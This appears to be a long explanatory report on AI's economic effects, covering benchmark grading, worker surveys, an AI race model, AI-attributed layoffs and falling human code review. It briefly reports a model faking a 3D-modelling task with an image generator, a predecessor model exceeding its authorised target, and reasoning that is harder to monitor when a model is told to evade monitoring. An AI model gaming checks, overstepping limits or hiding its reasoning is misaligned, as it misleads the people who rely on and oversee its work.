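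The July tests also show that an automated check can easily overrate AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom but used an image generator, not the 3D model, to produce an attractive picture of the room. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI judges do unreliably. A firm that relied on such a judge would have paid for many failed projects, and the problem would have been worse with the newer models.

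Tests of this kind also become outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients now combine skills in new ways. Most of the 240 projects predate that change.

### The tasks workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tested whether start-ups automate the tasks workers most want to be rid of. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. For each task they knew from their own job, workers considered whether they enjoyed it and whether losing it would threaten their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it completely. A panel of 52 AI specialists rated how well current AI agents could do the same tasks.

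Workers on balance favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the figure was 17.1%. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI.

Shao and colleagues then had an AI model read the descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, and match each company to the tasks its product might do.

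| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers do not want it automated** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

The bottom row held 41.0% of the matches, which Shao and colleagues call a critical mismatch. But they found no significant difference between the four groups in the average number of companies per task. Start-ups that ignored workers' wishes would produce the same pattern. The audit therefore suggests that start-ups are indifferent to what workers want, and it provides no evidence that they seek out the tasks workers want to keep.

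Occupation mattered much more. The matches clustered in software development and business analysis, where pay is high, the work is digital and software company founders know the job from experience. The audit cannot show how much each of these factors explains the clustering.

It also covers only companies backed by one investor, Y Combinator, and gives a two-person start-up the same weight as a company with thousands of customers. A match shows that a product is relevant to a task, but not whether it replaces or helps the person doing it. The specialists rated the AI agents of early 2025, so many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left since then.

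### What customers use the models for

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, compared the Claude chat service with the company's API, through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. Automating use made up about half of chat conversations and 77% of API records. In the January 2026 edition, 45% of chat conversations were automating use and 52% were complementary use, so chat users have not moved steadily towards handing over whole tasks.

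The API figure is the better guide to what businesses build into their products, but it probably overstates how much businesses replace people. A program usually sends a complete request and waits for the answer, which looks like automation even if an employee then edits the result. An insurer's software might use Claude to summarise a claim for a claims handler who then makes the decision, and the records would show a task that Claude did alone.

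Price seems to deter business customers very little. Appel and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between kinds of task, a task that cost 1% more to run was used only about 0.3% less. The most common tasks were more expensive than average, presumably because firms use AI most where the results are worth most to them. These findings compare different tasks at one time, so they do not show how customers would respond if Anthropic raised its prices. But they are consistent with the GDPval costs, in which running the model was a tiny part of the total.

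Developers' design choices also affect how closely customers supervise AI. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can send the user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions and continues, but it waits for the user before consequential decisions. This saves time for users who are happy to leave the agent alone. It also means the model, rather than the employer, often determines which decisions are important enough to need a person.

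### When computer vision cost more than workers

Only a few years ago, the price of AI was a much greater obstacle. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated when computer vision (AI that interprets images) would be cheaper than paying people to do the same tasks. It included the cost of collecting images and of training, running and maintaining a system for each task. It found that automation would save money on only 23% of visual tasks, measured by the wages US employers paid for them.

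Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients for spoilage. Automating the checks would save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, far less than the bakery's own system would cost. A large chain could spread the cost over many bakeries. They therefore expected adoption to be gradual, unless costs fell quickly or specialist vendors served many firms.

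General-purpose models have since made both happen for many tasks. The developer has already paid to train the model, and a firm pays only for what it uses. OpenAI's models divide text and images into small units called tokens, and the company charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If a photograph takes up about 1,000 tokens, reading it costs a cent, and checking 500 photographs a day would cost the bakery about $1,800 a year.

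The system may still not be worth buying, because the bakery would need cameras and would have to find out how often the model misses rancid butter. The $14,400 saving is also spread over five people, at about two and a half hours a week each, so the bakery would keep it only if it could cut paid hours or sell more bread. Even so, the 23% estimate is out of date as a measure of cost.

### Racing to be first

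Developers also watch one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest value of

c − s

wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The symbol e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to be as bad as a disaster.

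If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, because a rival that dropped every precaution would overtake it if it chose a higher one. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to accept a safety level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to the rival. Losing to an AI that is 40% safe is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the rival would rather lose.

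The average chance of disaster depends on how far apart the teams tend to be. If each team's capability is a random number within a given range, the model implies these chances:

| | Capabilities between 0 and 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 67% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 83% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 42% | 12% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 67% | 27% |

A close race is more likely when more teams are developing AI, and losing it is worse for a team when the teams are more hostile to each other. Wide differences in the teams' capabilities reduce the risk because the leader is more often far enough ahead to be careful.

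Information about rivals can increase the danger. If two teams with e = 1 knew neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50% in the narrow range, and from 23% to zero in the wide one. Without this information, each cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, whereas a leader that can see a close rival will certainly lose unless it makes the cut. Public rankings such as the Remote Labor Index could therefore add to the danger, although customers and governments need them.

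The percentages are not forecasts, because the model rests on several strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and nobody can regulate the teams or enforce an agreement between them. Real developers release products every few months, several of them can be profitable at once, and they can lose customers over a harmful product before anyone builds a transformative system.

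Some safety work also helps to sell a product. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, whereas its predecessor did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. It tells customers they can delegate to the model with more confidence. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor when it is asked to evade monitoring, and that safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for an agent that stays within its instructions, but less reason to pay for reasoning that outsiders can monitor or for checks that mainly protect other people. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken these last two.

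*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety in any economy organised around growth, and that governments should favour AI tools that support people's autonomy over agents that act alone. The article does not test whether developers would build different systems under other economic arrangements. Rival governments might race to build AI for military reasons even if neither cared about growth. The article's claim that building AGI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue growth is also incomplete, because a company's wish for revenue does not automatically become its model's goal.

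### Competition for AI researchers

Developers compete for staff as well as customers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

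High pay could weaken safety work by drawing people into building more capable models, or by making safety specialists too expensive for universities and public bodies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. But many safety researchers also work in industry, and nobody seems to have measured whether rising pay has reduced the amount or quality of safety work.

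The best-known complaint about safety staffing came from Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. On resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. This is evidence of competition for resources inside a company, not of an effect of salaries. Leike then joined Anthropic to do similar work, which shows that competition between employers can also give safety researchers other places to work.

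### Automating AI research

An AI company that pays a researcher millions of dollars has an unusually strong reason to automate research. It also doesn't need an outside customer, because it can use its own models and keep the benefit. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, developers and regulators will have less time to test each new system, so whether this is already happening matters a good deal for AI risk.

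Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

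Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account a month later. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

The two accounts may be compatible. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress could stay steady even while AI does a growing share of the work. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered, or using the term loosely. The October report is the better evidence for now because it rests on measurements, but a steady trend does not show how fast progress would have been without AI.

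The 88% figure is also weak evidence of how carefully people supervise the work, because an engineer who adds a sentence of instructions could count as having contributed, just like one who redesigns a change.

### An agreement to slow down

In the race model, all teams would be safer if they agreed to take more precautions and could trust each other to keep the agreement. Competition law makes such agreements risky for companies. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

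The suit's claims are allegations, and similar public statements by several leaders do not establish that they agreed on anything. But customers can be worse off if competitors agree to hold back better products, even for safety reasons, and competition law exists partly to prevent that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

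A company can take more precautions on its own without an antitrust waiver, but it then bears the cost alone. A law that imposed the same precautions on every developer would remove the need for a waiver and spread the cost among them. Without such a law, the government could still explain which kinds of cooperation it considers legal. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

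## What employers say: surveys, layoff announcements and reversals

Developers can build AI systems that replace people, but employers decide whether to use them that way. Economists and central banks have asked employers the reasons for their decisions and how staff were affected. Executives know their firms' plans better than anyone else, but they may not know what AI has changed, and they have reason to describe layoffs flatteringly.

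### Why firms invest in AI

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Those whose firms had invested in AI rated nine possible motives for investing, from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important). Large firms are those with at least 500 employees.

| Motive | All firms | Large | Small |
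|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Better decisions and management | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Improving labour productivity | 2.71 | 2.78 | 2.66 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| Developing or improving products | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| Developing workers' skills | 2.01 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Reducing labour costs | 2.01 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| Reducing other costs | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
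| Upgrading equipment | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.55 |

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms want AI to raise productivity in the near term rather than to shrink their workforce. The Richmond Fed found much the same in its own business surveys in December 2025. But the two aims are hard to separate, because a firm can use higher output per worker either to grow or to employ fewer people. An executive planning either could truthfully tick "labour productivity", which also sounds better than "labour costs". Large firms cared more about labour costs than small ones, by 0.44 points, the widest gap in the table.

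The nine motives did not include keeping up with rivals or filling vacant posts, two of the pressures that matter most in economic models. The closest evidence on hiring comes from Duke University's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty*, which reports that about a quarter of the firms investing in equipment were doing so at least partly to rely less on labour. This figure covers all kinds of equipment and does not separate firms that found workers too expensive from firms that could not find any.

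A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by TechInformed, found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the firms with the largest productivity gains tended to be those that wanted new products or more customers rather than to save money.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports on a survey sent to every tax adviser on Germany's official register. The survey gave some firms new information about how much of their work machines could do. Those firms then expected faster profit growth, because they expected more revenue per hour in lower-skill jobs. They also expected AI to create new tasks.

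Firms' reasons for not using AI also suggest that its price is rarely the main obstacle. In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), cost was among the least common reasons firms in and around New York gave for not using AI. About half said AI did not suit their work. More than a third worried about privacy or security, and a similar share about accuracy. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 18% of firms that had not invested in AI found it too expensive, while 42% thought it was immature. A banker quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) blamed slow adoption on weak controls and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact).

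Fear of errors keeps some firms from deploying AI even when no law requires caution. But these answers come from firms that have not adopted AI, so they provide little evidence of how carefully adopters check for errors.

### Expected cuts and reported cuts

In *Firm Data on AI*, the survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firms over the past three years, but 26% expected it to reduce employment over the next three. The average expected reduction was 0.7%, which the paper equates to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. In a global survey by the consultancy Mercer, most business leaders expected AI to lead to layoffs.

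Regional surveys by the Federal Reserve cover shorter periods and smaller areas. The New York Fed asks firms about the previous six months, and its *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) also reports what they expected in the next six. The St. Louis Fed asks about the next 12 months. The Philadelphia Fed surveyed members of chambers of commerce, who may not be representative of firms in general, whereas the Census Bureau's survey is nationally representative.

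| Survey | What firms reported | What firms expected |
|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI*, four countries | Over 90%: no effect in three years | 26%: fewer staff within three years |
| New York Fed, August 2025, service firms | 1% laid off workers, 12% hired fewer | 13%: layoffs within six months |
| New York Fed, August 2026, service firms | 4% laid off workers, 15% hired fewer | – |
| St. Louis Fed, May 2026 | – | Nearly 20%: slightly fewer staff needed within a year; 49%: no effect |
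| Philadelphia Fed, chamber members | Most AI users: no effect on demand for labour | – |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, winter 2025–26 | 2%: fewer staff | – |

The New York figures for reported layoffs and hiring cover only firms that use AI.

Many firms can expect AI to cut jobs even when the expected overall loss is small. *Firm Data on AI* calculates its average by counting a reduction of up to 5% as 2.5% and any larger reduction as 7.5%. The small reductions expected by 18% of firms and the larger ones expected by 8% would together lower employment by about 1.05%. Gains at firms that expected AI to add jobs shrink the net reduction to about 0.7%.

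The same method would miss most of the effect of very deep cuts, because it would count a firm that planned to halve its staff as cutting 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred did that, and all firms were the same size, employment would fall by 0.5% while the survey average fell by less than 0.1%. A large firm's plans also affect total employment more than a small firm's do. Baslandze and colleagues found that large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected slight growth. Across all firms, the expected decline was less than 0.4%.

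Firms can also reduce employment without laying anyone off. In the Bank of England's panel, British firms that expected cuts planned to make about two-thirds of them by hiring fewer people. An accounting firm told the St. Louis Fed that AI had raised its capacity by 30% to 40%, which reduced its need for a planned expansion of staff. Nobody there lost a job, so a survey about layoffs would not capture the change. In New York, about 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, but about 13% had hired more.

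Most firms may not use AI enough yet to replace many people. Three-quarters of the New York service firms described their investment as minimal to modest, and at the median adopter only 17% of workers used AI. How a firm uses AI also seems to matter. In the Census data, firms that had built AI into more of their business functions, or spent more on it, were more likely to report job losses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found no significant link between job losses and employees' use of AI in their own tasks after accounting for these differences.

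The expectations could also be wrong. In August 2024, roughly 13% of New York service firms expected AI layoffs, about the same share as in 2025, but only 1% reported any a year later. But the two surveys covered different periods. The firms were predicting the six months to February 2025, while the later question covered February to August 2025, so it missed any layoffs in the predicted period. The 2024 survey found that 10% of AI-using service firms had made AI layoffs, so the reported share has varied considerably.

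*The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found a similar gap in an earlier Census survey. About 27% of firms using AI had used it to replace some of their workers' tasks, but only about 5% had seen employment change in either direction. About 12% expected such a change in the near future.

Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed reported that just over 20% of US businesses expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Predicting its effect on jobs is harder. The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* have a good record of forecasting their own firms' total employment a year ahead. But to say how much of a change is due to AI, they have to guess how many people they would have employed without it, and that guess can't be checked against later data.

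### Counts of layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals to the end of November 2026. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), from a Chinese financial site, reports how many of those cuts employers attributed to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the AI figures for May and October.

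| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

A single month's figure is very weak evidence of what AI can do, because a few large announcements can dominate it. The changes in the monthly figures do not mean that AI systems became far less useful between May and October and then recovered in November.

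The annual share is more stable, but its rise from 5% to 21% overstates the growth in AI-related cuts. These cuts were 160% higher in 2026 than in the first 11 months of 2025, which implies a 2025 figure of about 55,000, or 5% of all cuts. Much of the rise in share came from other cuts falling by half, partly because government cuts fell by 92%. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11%.

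Goldman Sachs keeps a separate count. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies announced and attributed to AI. Challenger's total since 2023 is 214,218, or about 193,000 without November. The two counts are fairly close, but both rely on what employers say, so their agreement does not confirm that AI caused the layoffs.

*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025) counted more than 170,000 affected employees for 2026 by early October, while Challenger counted about 121,000 by the end of that month. Duarte's running list has a higher total because its rule is looser. It also uses press reports and includes automation more generally.

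None of these counts includes a firm that stops hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave. Goldman, using a model meant to capture such changes, estimated AI's net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. The announced layoffs have averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023. The two figures cover different periods, and Goldman's subtracts any jobs AI adds, but the gap suggests that announcements miss much of the displacement.

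### Why a firm might name AI wrongly

A company that cuts staff because sales are falling can make the cut sound like progress to investors by saying that AI now lets it do the same work with fewer people. Technology companies expect investors to be interested in AI and labour, since Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the IT companies in the Russell 3000 share index that had reported third-quarter results mentioned the two together on their earnings calls.

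AI can also cause layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Suppose a company spends an extra $45 million on computing and pays for it by cutting 300 jobs that cost $150,000 each. AI is the reason for the cuts, but the company may have dropped the work or given it to the remaining staff. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April 2026 that the money for the roles being cut was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. Such cuts are a particular concern for oversight because the company adds AI systems while losing staff, with no evidence that it needs fewer people.

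Many technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic, and executives may also blame AI for the later cuts to avoid admitting that they over-hired. Firms that expect staff or customers to be angry about AI may do the opposite and blame the economy. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason employers gave for cuts in November.

A layoff announcement may itself contain evidence that AI caused the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger and the labour market data company Lightcast say a plan has to name the work AI changes. An insurer that says AI has replaced 200 claims handlers is more believable if it can say which claims AI now settles, since when, and with how many errors. If the insurer cuts recruiters, lawyers and office managers in the same proportion as claims handlers, cost is a more likely explanation.

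What happens after the layoffs is even better evidence. If AI has taken over the work, the company should be able to do as much as before without overtime, new contractors or quiet rehiring. Comparing the company with rivals that use less AI also helps. If the rivals are cutting just as many claims handlers, a fall in demand may explain the cuts at all of them.

### Klarna

In a February 2024 press release, the Swedish payments company Klarna gave unusually detailed figures for the first month of the AI customer service assistant it had built with OpenAI. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant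 to add $40 million to its profit that year.

These were measured results, but Klarna chose and published them itself. "Equivalent work" refers to a volume of chats, not a number of layoffs. Klarna also bought most of its customer service from outside firms, so many of the lost jobs would have been on other companies' payrolls. Equal average satisfaction could also hide poor service in difficult cases, especially if the assistant got the easier questions.

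In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It kept its AI assistant but reversed the decision to rely on it so heavily, a change many commentators treated as the assistant's failure. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved the company $60 million.

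Klarna could see its savings immediately, but it took more than a year to change its policy in response to the loss of quality, even though poor customer service is easier to notice than an accounting error.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

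In August the bank apologised, saying it had not properly considered all the relevant business needs and that the jobs were not redundant. It let the affected employees choose whether to stay. Once again, the employer reversed the job cuts but kept using the bot.

Both sides' figures could have been right. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week for some other reason while the bot handled 2,000, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer than before. The bot would have saved work, but not enough to justify any layoffs. The remaining calls might also take longer, because a bot tends to resolve the simple ones. A firm that counts only the calls its AI system handles will miss both effects.

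The error became public because a union had members answering the phones and a reason to challenge the bank. Where nobody outside management can see the workload, a firm could make the same mistake and quietly correct it by hiring contractors. Public reversals are therefore a poor measure of how often firms replace people too early.

### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made a far larger cut on 26 February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He said the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with smaller teams had changed how a company could be run. Block's shares rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading.

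The rise in Block's share price shows that investors liked the plan, but it came before the company had operated with fewer employees. Investors would have welcomed lower costs whether AI replaced the employees or Block had never needed them. The announcement did not show that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people.

Over-hiring is a serious rival explanation for the cut. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, and was still more than 50% larger than that after the cut. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, but said that it had corrected this in 2024 and had since taken on more complicated businesses such as lending. Both explanations may be partly true, and the headcount alone cannot show how much each contributed.

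Dorsey also said that he preferred one deep cut to repeated smaller ones. That may be kinder to the employees who stay, since they do not have to wait for the next round. But a company that cuts 40% of its staff at once, instead of starting with 5%, loses the chance to find out whether its AI systems cover the work while it still has enough experienced people to step in if they do not.

### Procter & Gamble

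Technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian announced many of the AI-related job cuts earlier in 2026, and by November employers in other industries were announcing them too. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how their work gets done. The insurer Allstate, for example, plans to cut staff as part of an AI efficiency programme.

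Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. According to CFi.CN, it will do this through automation. The plan probably explains much of that month's jump in the Challenger figures, since employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If so, the figures count in a single month cuts that will take about four years to complete.

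The company has no results to report yet and nothing to reverse. It may not need many layoffs. If 6% of these workers left each year for ordinary reasons and the company replaced none of them, their number would fall by 22% in four years, which is within the target. For a 30% reduction, about 8.5% would have to leave each year. The phrase "AI and automation" may also refer more to factory and warehouse machines than to the AI systems that office workers use.

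Cutting jobs slowly gives Procter & Gamble time to find out which machines work before it loses the people who know how to run the plants without them. But if the cuts depend on who happens to leave, the company cannot choose whose experience it keeps.

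## Records of human review under production pressure

The employers in these accounts said how many jobs they had cut but gave little detail about who now checks the AI's work. Software companies have better records of checking, because the systems that store their code log who wrote each change, who reviewed it and how long the review took. Most of the evidence on checking under production pressure therefore comes from programming.

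### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product. The company put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

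The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 46% above its earlier level by April 2026.

He and colleagues made these two estimates with a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for users and non-users alike, and could reflect AI tools that helped everyone, such as automated reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied the company's output by somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is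 uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and stricter comparisons gave smaller effects.

Judging by the records, engineers seldom split one change into two just to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company's reviewers had far more code to read, though these figures don't show that the added code was useful.

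### Who reviewed the extra code

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. AI reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and within months of the order it had overtaken the share with a human review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%.

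Because the total grew so much, these percentages give an incomplete picture. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, which divide roughly like this:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

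The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, but the number approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten of the merged pull requests that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests were merged without human comments. Late in the period, the company began sending some of these through AI review and automatic approval.

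It is harder to say that the order caused the decline in human review. The order, the spread of AI programming tools and the arrival of automated reviewers came at nearly the same time, and the automated reviewers covered everyone's work, including that of developers who did not use AI. He and colleagues had no similar company without a target to compare with, and such a company might have bought the same automated reviewers, so they present the review figures as descriptive. Still, a firm that demands twice the output with only 50% more reviewers has to make up the shortfall in review hours somehow, and this one did so mostly by having people review a smaller share of the code.

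### Whether the missing review was needed

The company may have lost little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. Half of all pull requests got silent approvals before the order, which suggests that much of the old review was a formality. The automated reviewers may also have caught many of the faults that people used to catch.

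Alternatively, the losses may not have shown up yet. Somebody has to notice a fault before a change can be reversed or quickly fixed, and fewer people were now reading the code. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year. The pull requests had also become larger and less routine, so they probably needed more attention than before.

Reversals are an imprecise measure even of faults that people notice. If weaker review let through one more serious flaw per 1,000 pull requests, and developers reversed every flawed change, the share of reversals would rise by 0.1 percentage points, less than the study could reliably detect. At the company's average of about 7,000 pull requests a month, that would be about seven more serious flaws a month.

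Besides finding faults, code review teaches reviewers how their colleagues' code works, and they need that knowledge when something breaks and the author is away. An automated reviewer may find the same faults without giving anyone that knowledge.

He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not suddenly drop and that they cannot rule out slower damage. The company could find out more by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed. For silent approvals, the existing records do not show whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked approve. The company could plant known errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest for other kinds of review, and see how many the reviewers catch.

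### Much more code, slightly more software

If people are still checking AI-written code, much of it should pile up before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found something like this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They studied three generations of AI tools: those that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, since people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

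With all three kinds of tool, output at each stage of production was this many times its earlier level:

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort such as reviewing, most of which still comes from people in the later stages. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both matter equally at the start, and AI multiplies the incoming code by A while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

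(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%, the most that extra code alone can add. Doubling both the code and the human effort would double output.

This helps to explain why pressure for output may turn into pressure on reviewers. Once code is plentiful, a manager gains almost nothing from having AI write more of it, but a great deal from speeding up the human stages or letting work skip them. The software company in the other study did both to some extent, adding reviewers and letting more work skip review.

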